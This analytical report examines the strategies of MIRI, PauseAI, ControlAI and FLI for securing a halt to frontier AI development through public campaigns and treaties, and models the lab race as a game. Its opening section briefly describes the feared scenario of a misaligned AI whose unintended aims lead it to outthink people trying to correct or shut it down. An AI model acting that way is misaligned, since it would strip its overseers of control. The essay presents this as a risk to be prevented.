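# Why groups that want AI development halted rely on public movements and treaties

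## The four groups, their demands and three explanations for their strategy

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), are trying to build it. The campaign group ControlAI says in *Superintelligent AI* that the labs could succeed before 2030.

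The worry is that people could lose control of AI. Engineers create a modern AI model by training a very large network on data until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand only part of what goes on inside it. If such a system had aims its makers never intended, and could outthink anyone who tried to correct it or switch it off, people might lose the power to decide what happens next. Some researchers think this would lead to human extinction.

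Four organisations want an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). One calls this a pause and another a prohibition. These halt groups pursue it through public campaigns, legislation and, they hope, a treaty. Yet only a handful of companies do the work, and PauseAI's *Theory of Change* acknowledges that people inside the labs tend to understand the risks. Persuading a few hundred of them looks easier than moving dozens of governments. Why, then, do the groups not focus their effort on the labs?

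### Who they are and what they ask for

MIRI is the oldest of the four. From 2000 until about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, and then it turned to warning about the danger (MIRI, 2025). Its communications team has roughly seven people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025. A second team drafts treaty text and meets officials. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the proceeds of the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

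MIRI wants a global halt on frontier AI development. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and restrict research, so that people had time to learn how to build AI safely. When FLI published an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause for at least six months, Yudkowsky did not sign it. He explained in TIME that he thought six months was better than nothing, but far too little.

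Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI, a volunteer movement, in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes count thousands of supporters in more than 15 countries. They put the cost of three years' work at under $600,000, less than a tenth of what MIRI spent in 2025 alone. The largest protest they could cite at the time drew 300 people in London. PauseAI's British branch drew a larger crowd on 21 November 2026, which Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* puts in the hundreds and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* puts at about a thousand.

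The movement demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, which a binding treaty would eventually secure. In its detailed proposal, PauseAI (2024) drew the line at GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. A general system would fall under the pause if it met any one of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
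- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Training above the line could resume only once developers could guarantee safety, and then only under democratic control. If the control problem turns out to be unsolvable, training would never resume. Narrow systems, such as software that spots cancer in medical images, would be exempt. da Rui and Fournes openly treat the pause as a means to an end. They would back a better measure if one appeared, but they think a movement can rally only behind a single clear demand. The slogan is therefore partly an organiser's choice and doesn't reflect the full range of policies PauseAI's leaders would accept.

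PauseAI US is a separate legal entity from PauseAI, according to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* by Elmore, who runs it. PauseAI US explained on its fundraising page that it is separate because it lobbies and has to follow American lobbying law closely. It trains volunteers to press their own representatives, and reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers. Elmore writes in her profile on the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page that the group wants a treaty that pauses frontier development until there is representative oversight and the work can go on safely. The two organisations have since fallen out, and PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US.

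ControlAI tries to persuade legislators. Its founder is Andrea Miotti, and Built In's *ControlAI* gives its founding year as 2023. By the time *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) came out, the group had fewer than 15 staff, who had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 offices of the US Congress. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, the group is a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of non-profit that can lobby freely under US tax law.

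ControlAI demands that nobody, anywhere, build superintelligence. Its paper *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes national policies to achieve this. Governments would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and its precursors, such as AI that automates AI research or hacking. Companies would need a licence for advanced development and would have to demonstrate, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot, a lesser accident that alerts the world.

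FLI, founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It gathers signatures from famous people, commissions polls and grades labs on their safety practices. Since February 2026, it has also run a multimillion-dollar American campaign for AI regulation. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the call, said this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

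MIRI and PauseAI would immediately stop the training of stronger general models. ControlAI and FLI would stop superintelligence, so what they would ban depends largely on how they define it. FLI defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and ControlAI as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A system could easily meet FLI's definition but not ControlAI's, though ControlAI's ban on precursors would also cover some systems well short of either. FLI's 2023 letter first asked the labs to stop, but all four groups now make demands that only governments can enforce.

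### Tactics, access and leverage

Inside tactics influence a decision-maker through private persuasion, advice, employment or joint work. Outside tactics put pressure on the decision-maker through the media, petitions, protests and voters. Whether a tactic is inside or outside depends on which decision-maker is meant. For example, when a ControlAI adviser briefs a member of parliament, the briefing is an inside tactic with respect to parliament but an outside tactic with respect to an AI lab.

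da Rui and Fournes sort the field in a similar way, with a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer. In Moyer's scheme "reformers" work within institutions and "change agents" organise citizens. They cast ControlAI and MIRI as reformers and PauseAI as a change agent. The institutions in question are governments, however. So it would be wrong to say that the halt groups shun inside work. They do plenty of it, in parliaments and ministries, and what needs explaining is why so little of it goes on inside the labs.

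Access means being able to reach a lab's decision-makers and be heard by them. Leverage means being able to change what the lab does, through money, staff, law or reputation. A group can have access without leverage. MIRI's 2025 hiring plans included someone to maintain relations with allies, among them the labs' safety teams. These contacts may provide information, but a safety team does not usually decide whether its employer trains the next model. A group can also have leverage without access. PauseAI proposes to lobby Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. If any of the three stopped supplying the industry, labs would have to slow down even if they had never spoken to PauseAI.

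### Distrust, the race, or the groups' own position

One explanation is that the groups go to the public and to governments because they don't trust labs to keep their safety promises. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, said when endorsing ControlAI's campaign that the risks "cannot be left to voluntary commitments from corporations". In June 2025, PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind's London office over safety commitments it believed the company had broken. If distrust drives the strategy, the groups should treat a lab differently once it has kept its promises for several years, even when that put it at a disadvantage.

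But honesty alone doesn't make a lab reliable. MIRI holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. On that premise, a lab that keeps every promise and then builds superintelligence is as deadly as a dishonest one, so the only useful promise a lab could make would be to stop.

The race explanation is that even if one lab sincerely stopped, its competitors would carry on, so the groups want rules that bind everyone at once. PauseAI argued in its 2024 proposal that neither companies nor countries can be expected to give up a competitive advantage for long while others keep theirs. Da Rui and Fournes likewise agree with the lab leaders who say that one lab pausing alone is not a long-term answer. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying. If it is the real reason, people with full access to the labs, including those who run them,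 should also want binding rules, because access doesn't remove competitors.

The position explanation is less flattering. The groups may campaign because they have no way into the labs, or because their staff can do that work and their funders will pay for it. Elmore writes that after the 2023 letter she saw an approach that suited her and that nobody was trying. ControlAI built its British campaign on cold outreach, which takes persistence more than connections. If this explanation is right, a group should negotiate more and march less after gaining a hearing at a lab, and do the reverse after losing one.

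The part about funders looks weak. Elmore says that many charitable sources exclude PauseAI US because it is political. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one person said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a backer of AI safety work, had blocked all money for advocacy. The same fund matched $1.6 million of donations to MIRI in the 2025 fundraiser, so the rule either came later or had exceptions. Even so, people who chose their tactics to attract funding would probably not have chosen street protest. The part about staff does not fit MIRI's history well, because MIRI had done technical research for two decades when it changed course, and it hired communicators to suit the new strategy.

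The explanations part ways over what should happen when circumstances change:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Groups ease their demands on a lab that keeps its promises when doing so is costly | Groups press for the same binding rules however well a lab behaves |
| Race | People with full access to labs also want rules that bind everyone | Insiders who share the fear think one careful lab can manage alone |
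| Position | Tactics shift after a group gains or loses access, staff or money | Tactics stay put through such changes, or shift before them |

### Why the answer is hard to read off the evidence

All three explanations can be true of the same group. PauseAI accuses labs of breaking promises, argues that competition would defeat a lab that stopped alone, and runs on volunteers with little money. When each of several causes is enough to produce a strategy, removing one doesn't change the strategy. If a lab kept every commitment for five years and PauseAI went on marching, we could conclude only that PauseAI had another sufficient reason to march, not that its distrust had been insincere. The most useful cases are therefore people to whom one of the causes doesn't apply, such as a lab employee who has all the access they could want and still asks for a law.

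A group with few allies in the labs may have turned to protest because nobody would listen, but its protests may also have driven those allies away. The dispute between PauseAI and PauseAI US involved a similar question. PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character, arguing that vilifying people makes it harder to get them to negotiate. One commenter in the same discussion said that safety researchers at AI companies could write papers for PauseAI to show to politicians, but that this would hardly work if the movement also threatened those researchers with trials, as the commenter said Elmore had done. Another commenter defended such trials as ordinary justice, and a third did not see why a popular movement would want to negotiate with the labs at all.

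Distrust can also cause a lack of access, which makes the explanations harder to separate. Someone who thinks a lab is reckless is unlikely to apply for a job there. To an outside observer, that person looks the same as a campaigner whom the lab turned away. The two cases can sometimes be distinguished by the order of events. If a group had access and lost it only after going public, lack of access cannot have been its original reason for going public.

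## What the published plans say about getting from public concern to a treaty

Each of the four groups has published an account of how public concern could become binding law. They disagree about whom to convince and which countries should move first. They also explain why they don't rely on the labs.

### Making lawmakers understand

In 2023, MIRI concluded that governments had become more likely to pass meaningful rules, but it thought public opinion would have to shift further before they did enough. In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, explained how MIRI would try to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

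Duleba based her strategy on a worry about compromise. Lawmakers build coalitions by trading concessions, and she expected this bargaining to weaken a bill for human survival until it was useless. She concluded that lawmakers will pass strong enough laws, and enforce them, if and only if they understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI (AI with aims its makers didn't intend) would kill everyone, including their own children.

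MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. Some of them can't check a technical argument, so MIRI also wants to reach the advisers they turn to, especially people from national security who think carefully about risk. It wants the general public to hear the argument too, because elected politicians try to please their constituents. MIRI's *Take Action* makes the same point to volunteers, while conceding that raising awareness can't save the world on its own. Duleba did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and didn't think MIRI needed to.

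Several people advised her to be more diplomatic and conserve MIRI's credibility. She declined, writing that many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. She also thought that audiences had grown numb to political manoeuvring, and that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI for a while. This bears on the position explanation, because if MIRI lost access after 2024 through its bluntness, it had already decided to take that risk, so the loss can't have caused the strategy.

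In the meantime, MIRI asks labs and governments for something smaller, an "off-switch" consisting of international controls on the computing power that AI needs and ready-made procedures, so that they could halt dangerous development if they ever decided to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, compares this path with several others, including a light-touch world like today's and one in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. The researchers judged that every path except the off-switch and halt appears to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A politician can support an off-switch without believing that anyone will need to use it, so it is much easier to ask for than a halt. In April 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, President Trump told a television interviewer that there should be a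 "kill switch" for AI, though he may have meant something far narrower than international control of chips.

MIRI's public work since then has mostly followed Duleba's outline. She had proposed a short book for general readers, with a detailed online companion, and Yudkowsky and Soares published both in 2025. The book's endorsers included a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and MIRI reports that members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. MIRI's governance team joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. For 2026 MIRI planned to write less and to help other people raise the alarm with their own audiences. Its staff still made public appearances themselves. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that Soares spoke at a CNBC summit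 for chief executives and Bourgon discussed the dangers on Fox News.

Bourgon described the route from political concern to a treaty in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview. The United States and China would begin with regular talks between their governments. They could then agree on something small, such as not letting their companies openly release models with dangerous abilities like expert hacking. Compliance would be easy to check because open releases are public. Later agreements might cover disclosures about AI systems and hardware, advance notice of certain training runs and an inventory of chips. The two countries might then be ready to agree on a halt, which they would urge their allies to adopt. Bourgon would like to build up to this slowly, but he doubts that there are 10 or 20 years to do it. MIRI has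 also compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China is willing to negotiate.

### Giving politicians a reason to act

PauseAI's leaders think it isn't enough for politicians to understand the issue. In their essay, da Rui and Fournes imagine an expert from ControlAI giving a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing. She more or less believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and her constituents have never written to her about it. They report meeting such a politician at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

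They argue that an international pause requires five things:

1. a public mandate visible enough to make signing a treaty politically rewarding;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

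PauseAI says it supplies the public mandate, political will in several governments, and readiness for a sudden event. It leaves elite opinion and the framework mostly to credible experts and policy groups such as MIRI and ControlAI. It sometimes briefs politicians when that is easy, but it doesn't normally write policy. This division of work follows Moyer's idea that a movement stalls when one of its roles is missing or crowds out the others.

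The public mandate depends on a constituency, meaning organised voters whom politicians can see and count. Da Rui and Fournes base their account on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who held that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view it doesn't matter much if volunteers write clumsy letters, because experts make the argument and the letters show that voters care enough to write. PauseAI has since introduced a tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute. That will increase the numbers, but each email will show much less commitment than one that took an evening to write.

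Fournes adds an argument from his years in finance. Fund managers who lose money when everybody else does can blame the market and keep their clients, but those who lose money alone go out of business. He thinks a politician who speaks up early about extinction takes that kind of risk alone, and that a visible movement would make it a shared risk.

A co-founder of PauseAI Australia described something similar in a comment on the essay. At their first meeting with a politician's office, a staff member said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys showed that most Australians were worried about it. This is one conversation, but it supports the idea that concern can be widespread without politicians hearing about it.

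PauseAI expects the decisive moment to come from an event it can't schedule. Mark and Paul Engler, who write about protest movements, use the term "moment of the whirlwind" for a time when far more people than usual suddenly want to take part. PauseAI has built a system for responding quickly to such events and by mid-2026 had used it once, when Anthropic released its Mythos model. If enough governments were already under pressure at home when such a moment came, one with sufficient standing could convene the others, as Britain did for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. PauseAI notes on its website that treaties often start with a small group of countries and that others join later.

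da Rui and Fournes acknowledge a difficulty for their own theory: governments reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They answer that companies and states have much stronger incentives to carry on with AI. That is plausible, because hardly anyone stood to make a fortune from cloned people.

Commenters raised a different objection, that somebody else might capture the political will a movement creates. The industry could steer a popular demand for regulation into rules that entrench the largest labs, so one critic preferred quiet negotiation to a public campaign. Another commenter replied that every attempt at regulation has to gather political will, so the danger isn't specific to movements. PauseAI answers that a single clear demand and well-trained organisers make capture harder. Keeping to a single demand may be difficult,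 though. A volunteer director in Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI.

### Briefing everyone in the democratic process

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, published in March 2025, has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups, and convince them to take a stance on those policies. ControlAI calls the plan obvious and considers it a failure of civic engagement that nobody had genuinely tried it.

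The policies are the bans, licences and pre-use tests that ControlAI wants governments to adopt. It worked them out in *A Narrow Path*, an earlier set of proposals, then wrote briefs for individual countries so that each could adopt them immediately, and drafted bills for Britain and the United States. ControlAI lets any citizen or organisation follow the plan without asking, hoping to reach more countries than its own staff could cover.

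ControlAI wants individual countries to restrict superintelligence at home first, and then to build enough agreement and pressure for an international treaty. It argues that each country that commits makes a worldwide restriction more likely. After a pilot among British parliamentarians, it set out to win over the British government as well and to repeat the approach in the United States.

### Showing that opposition is widespread

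The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how to measure buy-in. Under these conditions, the labs couldn't lift the ban by deciding for themselves that their methods are safe.

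FLI says it aims to create common knowledge that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everyone knows about this opposition and knows that everyone else does too. People who worry in private may assume they are alone, and a long list of names shows them that they aren't. Fournes makes much the same argument about politicians, although PauseAI works mainly through voters and FLI works through famous people.

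The coalition is deliberately broad. The first signatories, according to Hardin, included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and put the early total above 50,000. By October 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures. In March 2026 it also promoted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and PauseAI.

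FLI published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Of those polled, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone who did not support the present course as an opponent of the race, but the poll answers don't establish that.

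A law would need to define superintelligence much more precisely than the statement does. FLI left the terms loose because it thinks the political will for a ban has to form first, and experts and legislators can then argue over the wording. It points out that legislators broadly agreed on the need to ban child pornography before they settled who counts as a child.

The demand in the 2025 statement divided people who agreed about the danger, even though its terms were loose. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Tegmark invited the chief executives of the American frontier labs to sign the 2025 statement, but none did.

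### Where the plans start and where they are weakest

| Group | Whom it mainly sets out to convince | Which governments would move first |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Lawmakers and their advisers | The United States and China, together |
| PauseAI | Voters | A small group of countries, with one convening the rest |
| ControlAI | Lawmakers, then the rest of government and public life | Any country willing to legislate |
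| FLI | General opinion, through well-known signatories | The statement names none |

MIRI needs lawmakers who understand the danger to act on it even when doing so hurts them. Bricmont's reply suggests that some won't, although a politician explaining her inaction to campaigners has an obvious motive to blame something outside her control. Bourgon cites Ronald Reagan as a hopeful precedent. He says Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and that this did much to persuade him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. But he also said that the world had already seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities, whereas nobody can look at a superintelligence. He told Clearer Thinking that he didn't know how to get from here to broad agreement among world leaders.

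MIRI's own staff also disagree about this step. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe wrote that they agree on the need for a global halt but differ surprisingly widely on how their audiences think and how change happens. The strategy Duleba published in 2024 therefore presents a more unified view than the staff hold. She came to see the disagreement about audiences as a major obstacle to getting material out.

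ControlAI's British pilot is some evidence against PauseAI's pessimism. More than 20 parliamentarians backed the campaign in under three months, over a third of those ControlAI briefed, even though no large bloc of voters was demanding it. But a lawmaker risks far less by signing a statement than by voting for a law that might drive an industry abroad. The pilot shows that briefings can get politicians to back a campaign publicly, while Bricmont was talking about the harder step that comes afterwards.

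ControlAI's plan also looks weakest at that harder step, because it needs some country to legislate before its rivals do. A country with no frontier labs gives up little by banning superintelligence, but its ban stops very little development. A US ban could stop much more, but for that reason the United States would give up the most if China carried on. ControlAI relies on momentum from the easy cases to bring about the hard ones, and doesn't explain why a British law would persuade an American government. MIRI avoids the problem by having the United States and China act together, and PauseAI avoids it by never asking any country to pause alone.

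PauseAI has the most trouble building the political will it promises in major powers. It had no organised presence in Asia when da Rui and Fournes wrote, though it was making contacts there. In the United States, PauseAI US does the organising, with its own leaders and approach. The national chapters da Rui and Fournes describe are in Europe and Australia, so PauseAI is weakest in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement a treaty most needs. More money might help in democratic parts of Asia. But it is hard to see how a constituency of the kind Tilly described would work at all in China, where citizens can't vote out the national leadership.

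FLI has the widest support but says the least about what happens next. Its statement doesn't name anyone who must act on it, and signatories describe its aims differently. Russell regards it as requiring adequate safety measures, Bengio speaks of advancing safely towards superintelligence, and the actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue superintelligence at all. A bill would have to specify which systems labs may not train and what evidence would lift the ban, and those details could divide some of them. FLI's separate campaign for regulation may provide some of what the statement lacks.

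### The reasons the groups give for not relying on the labs

None of the groups ignores the labs completely. MIRI asks them for an off-switch, Tegmark asked their chief executives to sign, and in September 2026 Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, called for pressure on AI companies to limit the use of AI to improve AI. All four nevertheless look to governments for the halt itself, and they give these reasons:

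| Reason | Who gives it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| If one lab stops, a less cautious one takes the lead | MIRI, PauseAI | Race |
| Lab staff understand the risks but have strong incentives to put capability first | PauseAI | Race |
| Competition law may prevent labs from agreeing to slow down together | MIRI | Race |
| The stakes are too high to rely on companies' goodwill | MIRI | Distrust |
| Companies sometimes call for regulation while lobbying against it | MIRI | Distrust |
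| Some lab leaders are reckless and won't stop willingly | PauseAI | Distrust |
| Labs underestimate how hard it is to control superintelligence | PauseAI | Distrust |
| Large technology companies can't regulate themselves | FLI | Distrust, though the race could also be the cause |
| Executives have known of the danger for over a decade and responded with fatalism and inaction | ControlAI | Distrust and race |
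| Other groups already do the conciliatory work, or nobody is doing ours | MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI | Position |
| Governments have become more likely to act | MIRI | None of the three |
| Nobody asked the public whether it wants this technology | FLI, PauseAI | None of the three |

MIRI and PauseAI make the race argument most explicitly. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that an agreement to slow down among the leading companies, including Chinese ones, would help. He thought it would still be fragile, because another company could refuse to join and because companies that jointly hold back a technology may be breaking competition law. Only governments could remove both obstacles.

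There are two kinds of reasons for distrusting AI labs. Some concern bad faith, such as lobbying against rules that a company claims to want. Others concern bad judgement, since an honest lab could still underestimate how hard it is to control a superintelligence. Da Rui and Fournes also distinguish lab leaders who feel trapped in the race from those who are willing to risk everyone's lives. The first group needs proof that rivals will stop too, while the second has to be compelled by law. A treaty would address both, so PauseAI can choose its strategy without working out which leaders belong to which group.

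The complaint about consent doesn't fit any of the three explanations. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, objects that the people building these systems haven't asked humanity whether this is acceptable. Similarly, da Rui and Fournes complain that the labs are racing without democratic buy-in. If a single lab had no competitors, kept all its promises and knew how to make superintelligence safe, neither distrust nor the race would be a reason to stop it, but FLI's condition of public buy-in would still apply. FLI, at least, appeals to the public partly because of who it thinks has the right to decide.

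When the groups cite their own strengths and those of others, they are explaining why they chose one kind of public or political work over another, not why they avoid the labs. Duleba wrote that MIRI doesn't organise protests because they don't play to its strengths and others are making progress with them. PauseAI leaves drafting policy to groups that are better at it. No group gives a lack of contacts inside the labs as a reason for campaigning.

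### What texts written to recruit and raise money can show about motive

The groups wrote most of these texts partly to win supporters, and some of them to raise money. When PauseAI had only enough money to last until October 2026, da Rui and Fournes wanted at least $300,000 a year to keep it running, and set out what it could do with $3.5 million. They argued that AI policy lacks an organised constituency and that, as far as they knew, only PauseAI was building one across continents. They may well be right, but a group that needed money would make the same argument whether or not it had first considered working with the labs.

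It is even harder to interpret what the groups leave out. A campaigner who went public because no lab would return her calls has little reason to tell donors that. One commenter complained that the essay by da Rui and Fournes said almost nothing about PauseAI's history with PauseAI US, and urged people asking for funds to be more candid. If they could leave out a dispute that many of their readers already knew about, we can infer very little from the lack of any complaint about access to labs.

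Admissions that don't help the writers' case are better evidence that they sincerely believe the race argument. Da Rui and Fournes accept that some lab leaders are caught in a race they can't safely leave, which excuses those leaders more than a group trying to stir up anger would want to. Bourgon also declined to guess at the motives of the people who run the labs, and dismissed the idea that they talk about extinction only to attract investors.

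Money is a poor explanation for MIRI's change of strategy. At the end of 2024, MIRI had reserves for about two years and was unsure where later funding would come from (MIRI 2024). A year later it still didn't know how many of its past funders would support work on communications and governance, and its book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. MIRI had therefore committed to the new strategy before it knew who would pay for it. PauseAI and ControlAI have campaigned since they were founded, so they have no earlier strategy to compare.

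## The argument that no lab or country can safely stop alone

MIRI and PauseAI base much of their case for a treaty on the race between labs. Two simple games help test whether the race would defeat a lab that stopped alone.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to stop or race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

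| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. A therefore gets 1 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer to stop and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A would gain by racing even if A were certain that B would keep a promise to stop.

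A government can make stopping the better choice by fining labs that race, as long as the expected penalty (the chance of detection times the fine) exceeds 1. With a 30% chance of detection and a fine of 5, the expected penalty is 1.5. If the other lab stops, racing then brings 2.5 and stopping brings 3. If the other lab races, racing brings −0.5 and stopping brings 0. A large enough fine works even if inspectors miss most violations.

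But the fine must apply to both labs, because if only A's government imposes one, A stops and gets 0 while B races and gets 4. A government can fine every lab in its own country, but no higher authority can do the same to the United States and China, so they would have to agree on the rules and penalties themselves.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lone pause would therefore delay superintelligence by roughly the leader's head start, or by more if competitors had been relying on the leader's work.

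Labs could also bring about a disaster without being greedy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten labs each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a superintelligence to be safe, there would be a 65% chance that at least one went ahead. With four labs, it would still be 34%.

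### When building superintelligence ruins everyone

The first game leaves out what the halt groups fear most. Suppose instead that everyone gets −10 if anyone builds superintelligence, and that any lab that races will build it. Two labs that stop still get 3 each, but if either races, both get −10. A lab now gains nothing by racing, since that lowers its payoff from 3 to −10 if the other lab stops and changes nothing if the other lab races. Labs that understand these payoffs don't need a fine to make them stop, but a lab that thinks it can control superintelligence will act as if the first payoffs still applied.

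Many people in the field are somewhere in between. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Let q be a lab's own estimate of the chance that superintelligence brings the −10 payoff. If it doesn't, the first payoffs apply.

If its rival stops, a lab that races can expect 4(1 − q) − 10q. When q is above 1/14, or about 7%, that is less than the 3 it would get by stopping too. If its rival races, the danger is the same whatever the lab does, but racing gets it 1 instead of 0 if things go well. So a lab that puts the danger above 7% should stop if it expects its rival to stop, and race if it expects its rival to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this kind of game a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the United States and China better than a prisoner's dilemma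 does.

The more dangerous a lab thinks superintelligence is, the less it needs to trust its rival. With these payoffs, it should stop if it puts the chance of its rival stopping above (1 − q)/(13q):

| Chance of catastrophe, in the lab's opinion | Confidence it needs that its rival will stop |
|---|---|
| 5% | It races even if certain |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 8% |

The payoffs are invented, so the exact percentages mean little, but the table shows why the halt groups combine public information with enforcement. Books and briefings can convince decision-makers that the danger is greater than they thought, which moves them to a lower row of the table. They then need inspections to be confident that the other side has stopped too, because two frightened governments that expect each other to cheat will both race. Decision-makers who still put the danger at 5% will stop only if racing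 carries a penalty.

### Whether fear can stop a race that has already begun

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) gives a reason to doubt that fear helps at all. If a rival is already racing, the disaster threatens a lab equally whether it races or stops, so the harm cancels out when the lab compares the two. The same is true in the trust dilemma above, where changing the −10 to −1,000 would still leave the payoff from racing against a racer 1 − q higher than the payoff from stopping. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AI that they expect to do more harm than good. He concludes that smaller disasters won't deter the race either. This is a problem for PauseAI, which is counting on some kind of shock to get governments to negotiate.

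Other models give more reason for hope. According to Tan's summary, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) found that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says the results differ because that paper modelled players who hadn't started racing yet. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

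Tan's result holds only if the danger is the same whether one side races or both do. If two racers push each other to cut corners, a lab can lower the danger by dropping out. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with only one racer. In the game above, a lab should drop out if its racing too would raise that chance above about 27%, and otherwise stay in.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this effect with two countries. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that pauses and wins is safe. In one case, the two countries are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, each country should then pause alongside its rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above about 8.9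 times, it should pause even if its rival races. If the uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

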